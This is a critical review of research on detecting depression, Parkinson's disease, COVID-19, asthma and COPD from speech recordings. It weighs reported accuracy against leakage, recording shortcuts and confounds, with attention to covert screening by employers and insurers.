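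Rachel Wiley and colleagues ran the Kintsugi model, unchanged, on recordings from other studies in *Cross-Domain Transfer of Depression Voice Biomarkers Depends on the Outcome Instrument* (November 2026). They describe the model's training data as calls, though Abramenko's paper describes prompted, single-speaker recordings.

The model's AUC was 0.706 on 189 interviews from DAIC-WOZ, a standard research collection in which adult volunteers talked to an animated interviewer and filled in the PHQ-8. It was 0.708 on 219 interviews from an enlarged version of the collection, which adds little because the two sets overlap. Other researchers have found recording shortcuts in these interviews, but the model never trained on them, so it could not have learned any. An AUC of 0.71 is therefore fair evidence that some of the signal carries over to new speakers and a new kind of talk.

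Wiley and colleagues also had recordings from women about 22 weeks pregnant who had filled in two questionnaires, the PHQ-8 and a modified Edinburgh Postnatal Depression Scale (EPDS). The EPDS concentrates on feelings, while the PHQ-8 also counts bodily symptoms. The same model, run on the same recordings from 136 women, had an AUC of 0.510 when measured against the PHQ-8, which is no better than guessing, and 0.645 when measured against the EPDS.

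One possible explanation is that the PHQ-8 counted effects of pregnancy as depression, since pregnancy disturbs sleep, appetite and energy whatever a woman's mood. The model's score had almost no relation to the answers about bodily symptoms. It correlated weakly with feeling sad (0.21), overwhelmed (0.20) and anxious (0.19), and most strongly with crying (0.26). It correlated about as closely with the anxiety questions on the EPDS as with the depression questions.

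Menne and colleagues found something similar using different software and a different questionnaire. Patients who reported more crying, indecision, or loss of pleasure or interest tended to speak and pause for longer, but bodily symptoms were not reliably linked to either.

This evidence is thin. A correlation of 0.26 accounts for about 7% of the variation in people's answers, and only the link with crying held up after Wiley and colleagues corrected for testing 17 questions. They had not planned to compare the questionnaires, and the gap between the two AUCs could plausibly be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.25. A survey error also gave every EPDS question the same answer options instead of its own, so they had to rescore it.

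Still, the near-identical scores and the pregnant women's answers both suggest that the model's output is better described as general distress than as depression. The model could miss someone whose depression shows mainly as exhaustion and sleeplessness, and it could give a high "depression" score to someone who is anxious but not depressed. An employer who saw that score would have no way of knowing whether the person was depressed or anxious.

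### Accuracy at the next site

The Kintsugi model was trained on tens of thousands of speakers. Models trained on a few hundred do much worse on new data. Wiley and colleagues trained one on 316 of the pregnant women, using acoustic measures and data about each woman's neighbourhood, and got an AUC of 0.494. None of the 16 combinations of speech task and depression definition they tried did better than chance once they corrected for the number of attempts. A version that used only the voice had AUCs of 0.505 and 0.478 on the two interview collections.

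The same kind of measures could distinguish recordings in the pregnancy study from those in the interviews with an AUC of almost 0.9. Differences between the datasets were far easier to detect than differences between depressed and healthy speakers. The women's voices may still have carried signs of depression, since the Kintsugi model detected some in the same study. The measures may have been inadequate, or there may have been too few speakers.

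For the German study, Menne and colleagues trained software on the Aachen participants and tested it on 39 people in Oldenburg. It separated patients from healthy people with an AUC of 0.63, down from 0.93 in the same group's earlier paper on the Aachen participants alone. The software flagged 19 of the 20 patients, but also 13 of the 19 healthy people. After a correction for age and education, the AUC was 0.59.

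A model given only each person's age, sex and years of education scored 0.67, better than the voice model. A standard depression questionnaire scored 0.82. The Oldenburg participants were older than those in Aachen, and the patients among them were less severely ill. These differences would have made the software less accurate, but an insurer's customers would differ from a hospital's patients in the same ways. With only 39 people, all these figures are rough, and the true value for the voice model could plausibly lie between 0.52 and 0.75.

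The accuracy of detecting depression from speech depends heavily on severity. Many studies compare diagnosed patients with volunteers screened for good health, which leaves out people between those extremes. One study in the review by Uy and colleagues used unselected patients and found that voice analysis only modestly outperformed a simple baseline. Accuracy rose substantially when the researchers kept only people with very high or very low distress.

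Maran and colleagues pooled the published results. Because many teams try several algorithms and sets of features on the same recordings, the review took both the best and the worst accuracy figure from each study. The best averaged 81% and the worst 66%, which shows how much the results depend on the researchers' choices. The higher average overstates how well the methods work, because when a team picks its best result after seeing them all, that result is usually partly luck. The reviewers judged 50 of the 105 studies to be at high risk of bias in at least one respect, and 35 of the 105 used DAIC-WOZ.

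Only two studies in the review by Uy and colleagues tested their findings on an independent sample. One applied an existing model to a new population, and the other checked timing measures on an outside dataset.

### From prompted speech to ordinary conversation

The kind of speech affects how well a model detects depression, even with the same speakers. Wiley and colleagues scored the pregnant women separately on each speech task, and the Kintsugi model did best when the women talked freely about their pregnancy and worst when they read aloud.

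| What people were doing | Speakers | Software | Label | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talking for a minute on a neutral topic | 5,353 US adults | Kintsugi | PHQ-9 | 0.79 |
| Answering an animated interviewer | 189 volunteers | Kintsugi | PHQ-8 | 0.71 |
| Talking about their pregnancy | Pregnant women | Kintsugi | Modified EPDS | 0.65 |
| Giving opinions on another topic | Pregnant women | Kintsugi | Modified EPDS | 0.60 |
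| Reading a set passage | Pregnant women | Kintsugi | Modified EPDS | 0.54 |
| Talking to a health-plan case manager | 671 members | Ellipsis | PHQ-8 | 0.81 |

The three results for pregnant women overlap too much to rank with confidence, though their order fits the idea that software works best on speech like its training data. The speaking task can also affect results in less predictable ways. In one study that Uy and colleagues describe, people's descriptions of a picture predicted how lonely they were, but the stories the same people told freely did not.

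The highest figure in the table comes from real conversations and is the best evidence that software can score an ordinary call, but the Highmark calls were not very ordinary. Mental-health case managers handled 84% of those in the final test, and more than half of the members scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. People are likely to talk about how they feel when they speak to a mental-health professional, and Karlin and colleagues gave the Ellipsis software's language model the transcript of both speakers. A case manager's responses to a member's distress could therefore have helped the software, even with the questionnaire removed.

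The words alone may account for most of the result. *Language-Based Detection of Depression with Machine Learning* (Fisher, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) pooled studies that used only spoken or written language and found an average AUC of 0.79.

The average error of about four points is less impressive than the AUC. Given the spread of members' scores, guessing the average for every caller would have been off by about five points.

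Calls with other case managers, who deal with surgery or physical illness, are more like the conversations an insurer has with most customers. The final test included 110 of these calls. The average error was 4.40 points, compared with 4.00 on the mental-health calls, and agreement between predicted and actual scores, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.46 compared with 0.55. Karlin and colleagues report an AUC of 0.81 for both types of call, but they also report exactly 0.81 for every age group, both sexes and every level of social disadvantage. Groups of such different sizes are unlikely to all match to two decimal places, so the error and agreement figures are a better guide.

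Three studies in the review by Uy and colleagues captured speech from daily life. Two analysed the phone calls of people with bipolar disorder, one of them for an average of 208 days. The third used a wrist-worn device to detect when older people with depression were talking. All three studied people who already had a diagnosis, and none screened strangers. Evidence from workplaces is just as scarce. One study recruited people by occupation, and its researchers estimated the stress of 89 French health professionals from short telephone recordings. No study in the review measured burnout.

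Ordinary talk may also contain too little speech to analyze. Wiley and colleagues asked each woman for about four minutes in total, yet only 149 of the 390 participants had recordings long enough for the Kintsugi model, which needs at least 30 seconds at a time. A caller who gives an account number and answers yes or no would provide much less. Software could join the fragments, but nobody has shown that a score made this way means the same thing.

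A company that used the model anyway could not tell from the scores how well it was working. Wiley and colleagues point out that the scores are spread in much the same way whether the model's AUC is 0.71 or 0.51, so a manager looking at a thousand calls would see a plausible range of high and low scores in both cases. To find out which case applied, the company would need to know which callers were depressed, and asking them would reveal the screening.

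Unlike most researchers, an employer or a smart-speaker company has months of recordings of the same person. Comparing someone's voice with their earlier recordings avoids the problem that some people always speak quietly. In one study that Uy and colleagues describe, models fitted to individual patients tracked changes in their depression better than models applied to new patients, which did little better than guessing. But the individual models had learned from each patient's repeated reports of their symptoms, which someone analysing a voice in secret would not have.

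## Detecting Parkinson's disease from speech

Parkinson's disease disrupts movement, and speaking requires intricate movement, so there is a stronger physical reason to look for signs of Parkinson's in the voice than signs of depression. The disease kills brain cells that make dopamine, a chemical needed for muscle control, and causes slowness, stiffness and tremor. *Machine Learning for Parkinson's Disease Biomarkers* (Pinto Neto and Pinho, 2026) puts the number of patients worldwide at about 8.5 million. Doctors diagnose the disease mainly by examining the patient, but by the time someone's movements prompt an examination, an estimated 50% to 70% of the dopamine-producing cells have already degenerated. Software that detected the disease from an earlier phone call could reveal to an insurer that a customer has an incurable illness the customer doesn't yet know about.

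### How Parkinson's changes the voice

Parkinson's can make the voice tremble or sound breathy, as well as quieter and flatter. Consonants blur, and the pace becomes uneven, with hesitations. Clinicians call a hoarse or unstable voice dysphonia, a weak voice hypophonia and poor articulation dysarthria, and a patient can have all three.

*Voice-Based Detection of Parkinson's Disease Using Machine and Deep Learning Approaches* (Sedigh Malekroodi, Lee and Yi, 2025) reports that 70% to 90% of patients have a voice disorder, which may appear up to five years before movement problems. That range includes mild disorders, so the share of patients software could identify from a call may be much smaller.

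*Digital Technologies for Symptom Monitoring in Parkinson Disease* describes a study in which a smartphone and smartwatch system recorded people with early, untreated Parkinson's reading aloud and holding vowels. Their recordings differed from those of healthy people of the same age, and the software measured a reduction in pitch even in patients whose speech clinicians had rated as normal. But it detected no further change over the following year.

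### Vowels, syllable drills and conversation

Most of this research uses a sustained vowel, with the speaker saying "aaah" as steadily as possible, often for several seconds. This gives a stable sound for measuring jitter and shimmer and avoids most differences between languages, but the tongue and lips barely move. To test them, the speaker repeats "pa-ta-ka" as fast as possible, which uses the lips, the tip of the tongue and the back of the tongue in turn.

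Conversation requires all of this, and the speaker must also join vowels to consonants, choose words and plan sentences. *Technologies for Assessment of Motor Disorders in Parkinson's Disease* calls running speech a more convincing test of impairment for this reason, but harder to analyse. People don't hold a vowel or recite "pa-ta-ka" during an ordinary call, and a company that asked callers to do so would reveal that it was testing them. Results from these exercises are therefore only indirect evidence about covert use.

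### The near-perfect early results

For years the field relied on a small University of Oxford collection of 195 sustained-vowel recordings from 31 people, 23 of whom had Parkinson's. *Applications of machine learning for computer-aided diagnosis of Parkinson's disease* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 47 papers on voice and found that 28 had used this collection. Researchers reported accuracies of 91.4% to 100% on it, according to *Detecting Parkinson's disease from sustained phonation and speech signals* (2017).

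Labelling all 31 people as ill would be 74% accurate. Leakage between the training and test sets probably explains much of the remaining reported accuracy. Each speaker gave about six recordings, and many papers did not report keeping each speaker's recordings in the same set. The 2017 paper also suggested leakage as a cause, and Zhang and colleagues found that the same speech samples often appeared in both sets.

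Detection was much less accurate over ordinary telephone lines. Arora and Tsanas (2021), in *Assessing Parkinson's Disease at Scale Using Telephone-Recorded Speech*, analysed sustained vowels recorded over the phone by 1,078 Americans with Parkinson's and 5,453 without it. Sensitivity and specificity were both about 67%. Tsanas and colleagues had earlier reported more than 98% accuracy with a similar vowel task in controlled conditions.

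Several things changed at once. Callers used their own phones, usually with some background noise, and nobody examined them to confirm what they said about their health. The phone recordings contained no sound above 4 kHz, while some of the most successful measures of a hoarse voice use frequencies from 2.5 to 10 kHz. Even 67% may be slightly too high. Arora and Tsanas split the recordings at random between training and testing, and callers had given nearly two each on average, so some voices probably appeared in both sets.

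Reported accuracy is still usually high. Pinto Neto and Pinho reviewed 264 studies that used machine learning to detect Parkinson's from any kind of data, including brain scans, walking and handwriting. Among the 252 studies that reported accuracy, the median for the best model was 95.3%. Only 20 of the 264 (7.6%) had run an external validation. The reviewers could compare a model's internal and external results in ten cases, and performance was worse on the external data in eight of them.

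The reviewers rated 98.1% of the studies as being at high risk of bias. The lack of external tests accounts for part of that figure, but 81.4% were still rated high-risk when the reviewers ignored that criterion. The sample favoured often-cited papers, so these shares may not hold for the whole literature. The reviewers also rated how burdensome each kind of test is to carry out, and voice scored lowest, at 1.0 compared with 4.2 for brain imaging. This ease would appeal to a company screening its callers as much as it does to clinics.

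### Scoring the silence

Recording shortcuts can inflate results even when no speaker appears in both the training and test data. In the September 2026 audit described earlier, Jouaiti and Ma looked for these shortcuts by training the same type of classifier on full recordings, on the silent parts alone and on the first second alone. The ranges below cover three sets of acoustic features. The guessing column gives the estimated best weighted F1 for a rule that ignores the audio.

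| Collection | Speakers | Guessing | Full recording | Silence only | First second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroVoz (Parkinson's, Spanish) | 112 | about 0.50 | 0.69–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 | 0.68–0.72 |
| MDVR-KCL (Parkinson's, English) | 37 | about 0.50 | 0.74–0.87 | 0.46–0.59 | 0.54–0.67 |
| TORGO (dysarthria, English) | 15 | about 0.50 | 0.72–0.87 | 0.82–0.90 | 0.75–0.87 |
| DAIC-WOZ (depression, English) | 275 | about 0.66 | 0.66–0.75 | 0.66–0.74 | 0.66–0.75 |

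The audit concludes that silence "frequently matched or exceeded" the full recording across all the collections. The depression interviews support this least. Several models scored about 0.66, which is what always answering "not depressed" would score when about 76% of participants are not depressed. After noise reduction, two of the three feature sets scored only 0.61 and 0.62 on the full interviews, worse than that constant answer. One feature set reached 0.74 from silence, but with about 55 people in the test portion, its lead over the constant answer comes to roughly four people. These results may reflect a weak model more than a shortcut.

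The results from only the first second of these interviews are also odd. They match the full-interview results to two decimal places for all three feature sets. This could be a coincidence or a processing mistake.

NeuroVoz gives the audit firmer support because its two groups are nearly equal in size, so guessing would score only about 0.50. Classification from silence scored well above that, and noise reduction lowered the scores to between 0.48 and 0.62. Something in the background therefore helped to separate patients from healthy people, even though everyone was reportedly recorded with the same equipment and under the same conditions. It could be the room on different days, or the patients' breathing, which Parkinson's can affect and which a silence detector leaves in. The first second is a poor test here, since it contained speech in 90% of the recordings and many of them are short.

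MDVR-KCL, a dataset recorded on a smartphone, gave the opposite result. Models using only the silent parts scored close to guessing, and models using the full recording scored much higher, as one would expect if the disease were audible in the speech. But the dataset has only 37 speakers, with about seven in the test portion, and one of the silence scores jumped from 0.52 to 0.87 after noise reduction, so neither its good nor its bad results deserve much trust.

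The TORGO speakers with dysarthria had cerebral palsy or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control muscles. The classifier relied most on loudness, which depends on how far someone sits from the microphone. After Jouaiti and Ma evened out the volume, the classifier still scored 0.92 on silence. This is strong evidence that it used a shortcut, though the test portion can have included only about three speakers.

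### Another room, another language, another illness

In August 2026, Kopar, Gijsen and colleagues, in *Motor, Cognitive, or Corpus?*, measured how a Parkinson's classifier's accuracy changes as conditions differ more from those it was trained in. They used Spanish, German and Czech speech collections and ten ways of turning speech into numbers: nine pretrained speech models and a standard set of 88 acoustic measures. They left the speech models unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top. They then compared its balanced accuracy under the changed conditions with its balanced accuracy on new speakers from the collection it was trained on.

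Classifier scores fell by an average of 1.9 points on a second recording of the same people in the same session. They fell by 12.5 points between two Spanish collections, one clean and one noisy, in which different people did the same tasks. A classifier that scored 80% on the collection it was trained on would therefore drop to about 67% on the other. Patients in the two collections had similar severity scores, so milder illness does not explain the drop, though the noisy collection had only 40 people.

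Classifiers trained on clean recordings lost 16 to 19 percentage points on noisy ones, while those trained on noisy recordings lost 7 to 8 points on clean ones. A company that trained a model on its own noisy calls would therefore have some advantage over one that bought a model trained on laboratory recordings. Classifiers using the 88 standard measures lost the most, 32 points on average. In one case they lost 59 points, which leaves a score of at most 41%, worse than chance.

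Performance fell by 16.3 points when the classifiers were moved to a collection in another language. The collections also differed in how long patients had been diagnosed, which averaged about seven months for the German patients and almost eleven years for the Spanish patients. Speech models trained on many languages did no better than English-only ones. The best-performing layer of each speech model also varied with the collection. For one model and task, it was layer 24 in German, layer 1 in Spanish and layer 22 in Czech, which suggests that the classifiers were adapting to each collection as much as to the disease.

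Kopar and colleagues then ran the classifiers on a German cohort of older people doing memory and language tests. Of 540 combinations of features, training collection and task, only nine separated the 18 Parkinson's patients from 18 healthy people even moderately well, with both AUC and balanced accuracy above 0.6. With so few people, guessing would give a balanced accuracy above 0.6 about one time in eight, so the nine results could be due to chance.

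In all nine, people with dementia received Parkinson's scores as high as those of people with Parkinson's. The best German-trained classifier also separated the dementia patients from their own healthy controls, so it was responding to some effect of illness or to difficulty with the tests. Age, sex and education alone distinguished the two diseases with an AUC of about 0.74. After the researchers adjusted the speech scores for these three factors, the scores' AUC fell to between 0.50 and 0.55. The researchers describe this as a lack of evidence that the signal is specific to Parkinson's, which is fair given the size of the cohort.

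An insurer selling long-term care cover might not need to know which disease an applicant has, as a neurologist would, since Parkinson's and other diseases that affect speech can all be expensive. But people who have had a stroke, or who have a stammer or an unfamiliar accent, could also sound different from the healthy speakers in the training data, and most studies of Parkinson's speech don't include them.

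### Evidence of a real signal

Clinicians can hear Parkinson's in a recording, so the detectable differences are not all effects of the microphone. *Comparison of Speech Tasks in Human Expert and Machine Detection* (Plantinga, Sattari and colleagues, 2025) asked three neurologists and four speech therapists to listen to 64 clips of up to 30 seconds and decide whether each speaker had the disease. It also tested the same clips with a small classifier built on Whisper and trained on other people from the same Quebec collection.

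Whisper did about as well as the clinicians overall. It did better on mild cases, on the youngest patients (aged 53 to 62) and on the two spontaneous speech tasks (recalling a memory and describing a picture). The clinicians struggled with people speaking a second language because it was hard to tell whether odd rhythm or missing words came from the disease or the language. Whisper did not have the same difficulty. The 64 clips include only about 13 per task, so these finer comparisons are rough. All the recordings came from headset microphones in a quiet room, and Whisper may have used cues that the clinicians did not.

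Early disease is harder to detect. Zhong, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *A Benchmark for Early-stage Parkinson's Disease Detection from Speech*, defined it as mild symptoms within five years of diagnosis and tested three published methods on 30 such patients, none of whom appeared in the training data. Even the best method for each task varied greatly between the two Spanish-language collections:

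| Task | AUC on PC-GITA (Colombia) | AUC on NeuroVoz (Spain) |
|---|---|---|
| Syllable drill | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Reading sentences | 0.84 | 0.77 |
| Sustained vowel | 0.74 | 0.53 |

The averages were 0.83 and 0.68. Choosing the best method after seeing the results inflates these figures a little. When people read sentences, the AUC was about 0.1 lower for early-stage patients than for patients at all stages. Averaging ten sentences from the same speaker raised the AUC by 0.05 to 0.11. Zhong and colleagues did not test spontaneous speech.

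Software can also find vowels in continuous speech, so nobody has to ask the speaker to say "aaah". In *Continuous-Speech Parkinson's Disease Detection Using Acoustic and Inharmonicity Features* (Li, Momeni and colleagues, 2026), a speech recogniser marks where each word begins and ends. The software then finds the moments within the word when the voice vibrates most regularly and measures only the 20 milliseconds around each.

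On NeuroVoz, the AUC was 0.86 when people repeated short sentences. The best sustained vowel, "u", gave 0.83, while "a", the vowel most studies use, gave about 0.59. On a Swedish collection of 44 patients and 136 healthy people who talked freely into their own phones, the AUC was 0.91, with 80% sensitivity and 86% specificity. The researchers kept speakers separate between training and test data and adjusted for age and sex.

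The Swedish figure is the best evidence that software can detect Parkinson's in free speech on ordinary phones, but each result comes from testing within a single collection. In the audit, software scored well using only the silent parts of NeuroVoz, and cutting out the pauses does not remove room noise during the vowels. For the Swedish recordings, Li and colleagues had no information about where people were or how noisy it was. Some speakers also contributed hundreds of recordings, while a caller who phones once would give the software much less to average.

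### Men and women

A Parkinson's detector may work for one sex and fail for the other. The largest dataset in *Sex Differences in the Detection of Parkinson's Disease from Speech* (Akhaddar, Plantinga and colleagues, 2026) contained 690 samples of "aaah" that volunteers recorded on iPhones. The strongest speech model reached an F1 of 83% for women and 54% for men, and none of the five methods did better than chance for men.

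Age may explain part of the women's result. When the researchers kept only people aged 50 to 70 and matched the women and men by age, the F1 fell to 61% for women and 52% for men, although the dataset was also smaller. With 100 people, neither sex's result beat chance.

They also trained models on one sex and tested them on both, and report that these models don't transfer to the other sex. A model trained only on women from the age-matched set scored 56% on women and 53% on men, and one trained only on men scored 49% and 46%. None of the single-sex models beat chance on either sex, so the results can't show whether a working detector would transfer. Each model also had half the usual amount of training data.

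Other studies disagree about whether the disease is easier to detect in men or women. Akhaddar and colleagues cite one with an AUC of 0.93 for women and 0.86 for men, and another with an error rate of 22% for men and 30% to 39% for women. In the early-stage benchmark, all three methods did better on women, while Plantinga and colleagues found that both Whisper and the clinicians did better on men. The difference seems to depend on the recordings and the task, so a company could not assume that a detector's published accuracy applied equally to its male and female callers.

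### Two years of phone calls

The study closest to covert monitoring was Czech, and everyone in it had consented. In *Large language model analysis of real-world phone calls* (2026), Šubert, Illner and colleagues gave 74 people smartphones with an app that recorded their side of each call for up to two years. Participants could delete a recording within 24 hours, and the app uploaded the rest, more than 34,000 calls. Twenty-six participants had Parkinson's, 27 were healthy and 21 had a sleep disorder that makes people act out their dreams. Many people with this disorder go on to develop Parkinson's or a related dementia.

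The analysis used what people said and did not measure how their voices sounded. Whisper transcribed the calls, and language models measured how closely each sentence followed from the last, how varied the sentences and topics were, and how predictable the wording was. With 21 calls per person, these measures distinguished people with the sleep disorder from healthy people with an AUC of 0.82. Over two years, language also declined faster in the group with the disorder than in the healthy group. Two-minute monologues that the same people recorded in the clinic showed no significant decline, so in this study ordinary calls were more informative than a formal test.

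With groups of 21 and 27, the true AUC could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.7 to 0.95. Almost all the participants were men. Eight of the 21 people with the sleep disorder were taking clonazepam, a sedative, and none of the healthy group were, so the drug may explain some of the difference in speech.

The method runs on an ordinary laptop, which took about 70 seconds to process a minute of audio. It needs a lot of speech, though, about 55 minutes from 21 calls in which the participant spoke for an average of 2.6 minutes. Few insurers hold that much speech from one customer, but an employer that records its call-center staff would soon have it. However, those staff often follow a script, which limits the variety of sentences and topics that the software measures.

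## Detecting respiratory illness and other conditions from speech

COVID-19 gave researchers their largest test of whether software can detect illness from sound. Within months, millions of people had caught the same virus, a laboratory test could confirm who had it, and almost everyone owned a phone that could record a cough. A free test with instant results would have been very useful.

### The first COVID-19 claims

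In April 2020 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened a website where anyone could record a cough and answer ten questions about their health. Laguarta, Hueto and Subirana (2020), in *COVID-19 Artificial Intelligence Diagnosis Using Only Cough Recordings*, trained software on recordings from 4,256 of these volunteers and tested it on another 1,064. About half were infected. Among people who had taken an official test, the software had a sensitivity of 98.5%, a specificity of 94.2% and an AUC of 0.97. The team proposed using it to screen students and workers daily.

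The volunteers had recorded themselves wherever they happened to be, and some had diagnosed themselves. The team chose the uninfected ones at random, without matching them to the infected by country, age or symptoms. One component of the software gives particular reason for doubt because the team first trained it to tell English speakers from Spanish speakers by their coughs, which it did with 86% accuracy. After training on COVID-19, that component contributed more than any other to detecting infection. Infection rates differed greatly between countries in the spring of 2020, so a cue to where someone lived could have raised the score even if the cough carried no trace of the virus.

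By July 2022 there were 93 such papers, 44 of which reported an AUC or F1 above 0.90, according to *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening* (Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues, 2022). That study, which was part of the UK government's pandemic response and was published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2024, is still the best test of the idea.

### The UK study

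Coppock's team collected recordings from 67,842 people who had laboratory test results, 23,514 of whom were infected. Volunteers joined between March 2021 and March 2022 by two routes. Test and Trace, a National Health Service programme, mostly tested people who had reported symptoms. REACT, a national survey, tested a random sample of the population whether or not they felt ill. Volunteers used their own phones or computers to record a cough, three coughs in a row, three sharp "ha" breaths and the sentence "I love nothing more than an afternoon cream tea". Recordings of the sentence predicted infection better than recordings of the coughs.

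When the researchers split the volunteers at random into training and test groups, as most earlier papers had done, the best model had an AUC of 0.846. They then built a test set of 907 infected and 907 uninfected people, matching each infected person with an uninfected person of the same sex, ten-year age band, recruitment route and combination of symptoms. The AUC was 0.619 on this set and 0.621 on another matched set of people who had joined after the end of November 2021.

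Matching removed most of the software's apparent skill because of who had volunteered. Suppose that 90 of 100 infected volunteers have a cough, compared with 20 of 100 uninfected ones, and that the software detects only whether someone has a cough. It flags 90% of the infected and clears 80% of the uninfected, which gives an AUC of 0.85. Pairing infected and uninfected people who have the same cough status yields only 30 pairs, 20 with coughs and 10 without. The software gives both people in each pair the same score, so its AUC on the matched pairs is 0.5, no better than chance.

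The real volunteers differed in much the same way. Coppock and colleagues put the correlation between having symptoms and being infected at 0.66 among people recruited because of symptoms, compared with 0.15 in a general population where 2% are infected. The use of two recruitment routes added to the problem. He, Wang and colleagues (2026) reused the data in *Correspondence Is Not Transfer* and found that the route alone predicted infection in the main training set with an AUC of 0.997. Any audible difference between Test and Trace volunteers and REACT volunteers could therefore have passed for a sign of COVID-19, although He's team points out that this does not prove the models used such a cue.

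One could object that matching is too strict, because COVID-19 causes coughs and a cough is therefore relevant evidence of infection. Coppock and colleagues reply that people can simply report their symptoms. To check what audio would add, they assembled a test group that resembled the general population, in which 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms. The audio model had an AUC of 0.733, compared with 0.757 for a model that used only symptoms and personal details such as age. Combining the two raised the AUC to 0.787.

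That reply settles the matter for a health service, which can ask people about their symptoms. An employer or insurer that wants to hide its interest in someone's health could use a single spoken sentence instead, which was nearly as informative as a list of symptoms. But the sentence mostly showed that the person sounded ill, which a colleague on the phone might also notice.

The remaining AUC of 0.62 may not reflect the virus either. In one exploratory check, the researchers removed the cases that a model could classify without using sounds characteristic of infected people, and balanced accuracy fell to 0.51. They suspect that unreported symptoms or the recording environment explain part of the remaining AUC, but they do not consider the checks conclusive.

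### COVID-19 models since the pandemic

Newer models have not recovered the lost accuracy. He and colleagues tested three audio models, two of them built for health sounds, on the matched UK volunteers in October 2026 and got AUCs of 0.54 to 0.58. They kept the models' internal settings fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top, so full retraining might have done somewhat better. They also trained the software to link each recording to a profile of the speaker's age, sex and symptoms. This made the speaker's sex easier to recover from the software's output than training with shuffled profiles did, but it did not consistently improve disease detection across four datasets.

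Models also perform much worse on a collection they weren't trained on. In *Fine-tuning Pre-trained Audio Models for COVID-19 Detection*, de Brito, de Souza and colleagues (2025) balanced two public cough collections by age and sex, trained four models on each and tested them on the other. The best AUC within a collection was 0.82, while AUCs between collections ranged from 0.43 to 0.68. An earlier study they review reported AUCs of 0.92 and 0.93 within the same two collections, and 0.53 and 0.57 between them.

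*SympCoughNet* (2025) still reports high AUCs, 0.94 to 0.95 within single age groups and sexes and 0.79 to 0.88 within groups that share a symptom. But its model takes symptoms as an input along with the cough, so these results cannot be credited to the audio alone. Also, among people who share one symptom, such as a sore throat, the infected and uninfected can still differ in every other symptom, which the UK matching did not allow. According to the review in *Voice EHR* (2025), there was no significant evidence that voice or audio software improved COVID-19 screening during the pandemic, and many of the models were never put into use.

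### Respiratory illness in ordinary conversation

Studies of coughs recorded on request reveal little about what an employer could learn from a call. The largest study of ordinary conversation, *Conversational speech for respiratory triage in primary care* (Ravi and Noufi, 2026), came from a company, Amplifier Health, in July 2026. Ravi and Noufi analysed 514,377 visits by 379,225 adults to a US network of clinics. The recordings came from software that captures consultations to write the doctor's notes. They isolated the patient's speech, typically 28 seconds of it, computed 412 measures of its sound, and used the doctor's diagnosis codes as labels.

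The model distinguished patients with an acute respiratory illness from patients with other acute complaints, such as headaches or stomach problems, with an AUC of 0.745. It was less accurate at telling pneumonia from bronchitis (AUC 0.615) and strep throat from other sore throats (0.602). All of these people were ill enough to see a doctor. The study did not test whether the model could tell ill people from healthy ones, which is the comparison an insurer would want and may be easier.

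The voice model distinguished COVID-19 from other acute respiratory infections with an AUC of 0.694. A rule based only on the calendar month of the visit did as well, at 0.700, because COVID-19 comes in waves. The voice model's median AUC among visits in the same month was 0.698, so it was not just picking up the season. But at the rate of COVID-19 in these clinics, about nine in ten of the people it flagged would not have had COVID-19.

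Ravi and Noufi tested their models on patients from cities left out of training, and the AUC fell by no more than 0.02. When they trained on California and tested on the rest of the country, or the reverse, the model for acute respiratory illness still had an AUC of 0.72. The model separating pneumonia from other lower respiratory infections dropped to between 0.53 and 0.56. The patient's home city predicted that diagnosis better than the voice did, perhaps because clinics in different places use the codes differently. All the recordings came from one clinic network, so these tests are not a full external validation.

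The study is also a precedent for how to gather such data. The clinics disclosed research use of the recordings in their privacy notice and excluded patients who opted out. A patient who never read the notice would not have known that anyone was analysing the sound of their voice.

### Asthma and chronic lung disease

Asthma narrows the airways, which leaves less air to drive the voice. Researchers can provoke this narrowing with methacholine, an inhaled drug. *Vocal biomarkers correlate with FEV1 variations during methacholine challenge* (2025) links phone recordings made during such a test to FEV1, the volume of air a person can force out in one second. This is stronger evidence of a physical effect than comparing patients with healthy people, because each person's age, sex and accent stay the same while their airways change.

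Sonde Health, which sells voice analysis, tested its asthma software with a New York medical centre. Larsen, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Respiratory-Responsive Vocal Biomarker for Asthma Exacerbation Monitoring*, followed 84 adults with asthma for 90 days. Each day the patients held an "ah" for six seconds, blew into a meter and reported how they felt. The study counted a flare-up when a patient's meter reading was more than 20% below their personal best on a day they also felt unwell. Flare-ups were 2.15 times as likely when the voice score was 65 or more out of 100. If 10% of low-scoring sessions were flare-ups, about 21% of high-scoring ones would be, so most high scores would still be false alarms.

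Adjusting for each patient's usual score raised the ratio to 3.57. But Larsen and colleagues calculated the usual score from symptom-free days across the whole study and set the adjusted cut-off after seeing the data. An employer scoring calls in secret would not know which days were symptom-free.

Chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) permanently restricts airflow and mostly affects older people, whose voices change with age anyway. *Separating Voice from Age in COPD Screening* (Kafentzis and Arvaniti, 2026) re-examined a Swedish collection of 1,246 held vowels from 68 people. The collection's creators had reported an AUC of 0.82 and described the patients and healthy volunteers as matched by age. When each person was counted once, the groups were not matched, and eight of the 37 healthy volunteers had no patient within five years of their age. Averaging age over recordings had hidden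 the gap because some people contributed many more recordings than others.

Kafentzis and Arvaniti paired speakers of the same age from the two groups. On these pairs, age alone did no better than guessing, while a model using only voice reached an AUC of 0.717. With about two dozen pairs, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.55 to 0.86. Models that also received the speaker's age did worse, at 0.53 to 0.68, because they had relied on age in training and learned less from the voice. Something other than age therefore separates the two groups, though Kafentzis and Arvaniti cannot exclude differences in how people recorded themselves.

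Khanom, Supty and colleagues (2026), in *SpiroPhonia*, collected conversational speech from online videos, using searches such as "COPD patient interview". Their data covered 102 people who described having COPD or another chronic lung condition and 99 people the researchers classed as healthy. On 41 speakers who were not in the training data, their best model had an AUC of 0.87. Pauses were among the most useful measures, as one would expect with people who are short of breath.

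Some of the healthy speakers in the collection came from professions that demand fit lungs, which makes their contrast with the patients sharper than it would be in an ordinary workforce. The patient interviews may also come from different channels and microphones than the videos of healthy people. Khanom and colleagues filtered the sound and removed background noise, but did not test the model on silence or on videos from another source. They did not ask the speakers for consent because the videos were public. The patients had talked openly about their illness, but the method could be run just as easily on a video by someone who had not.

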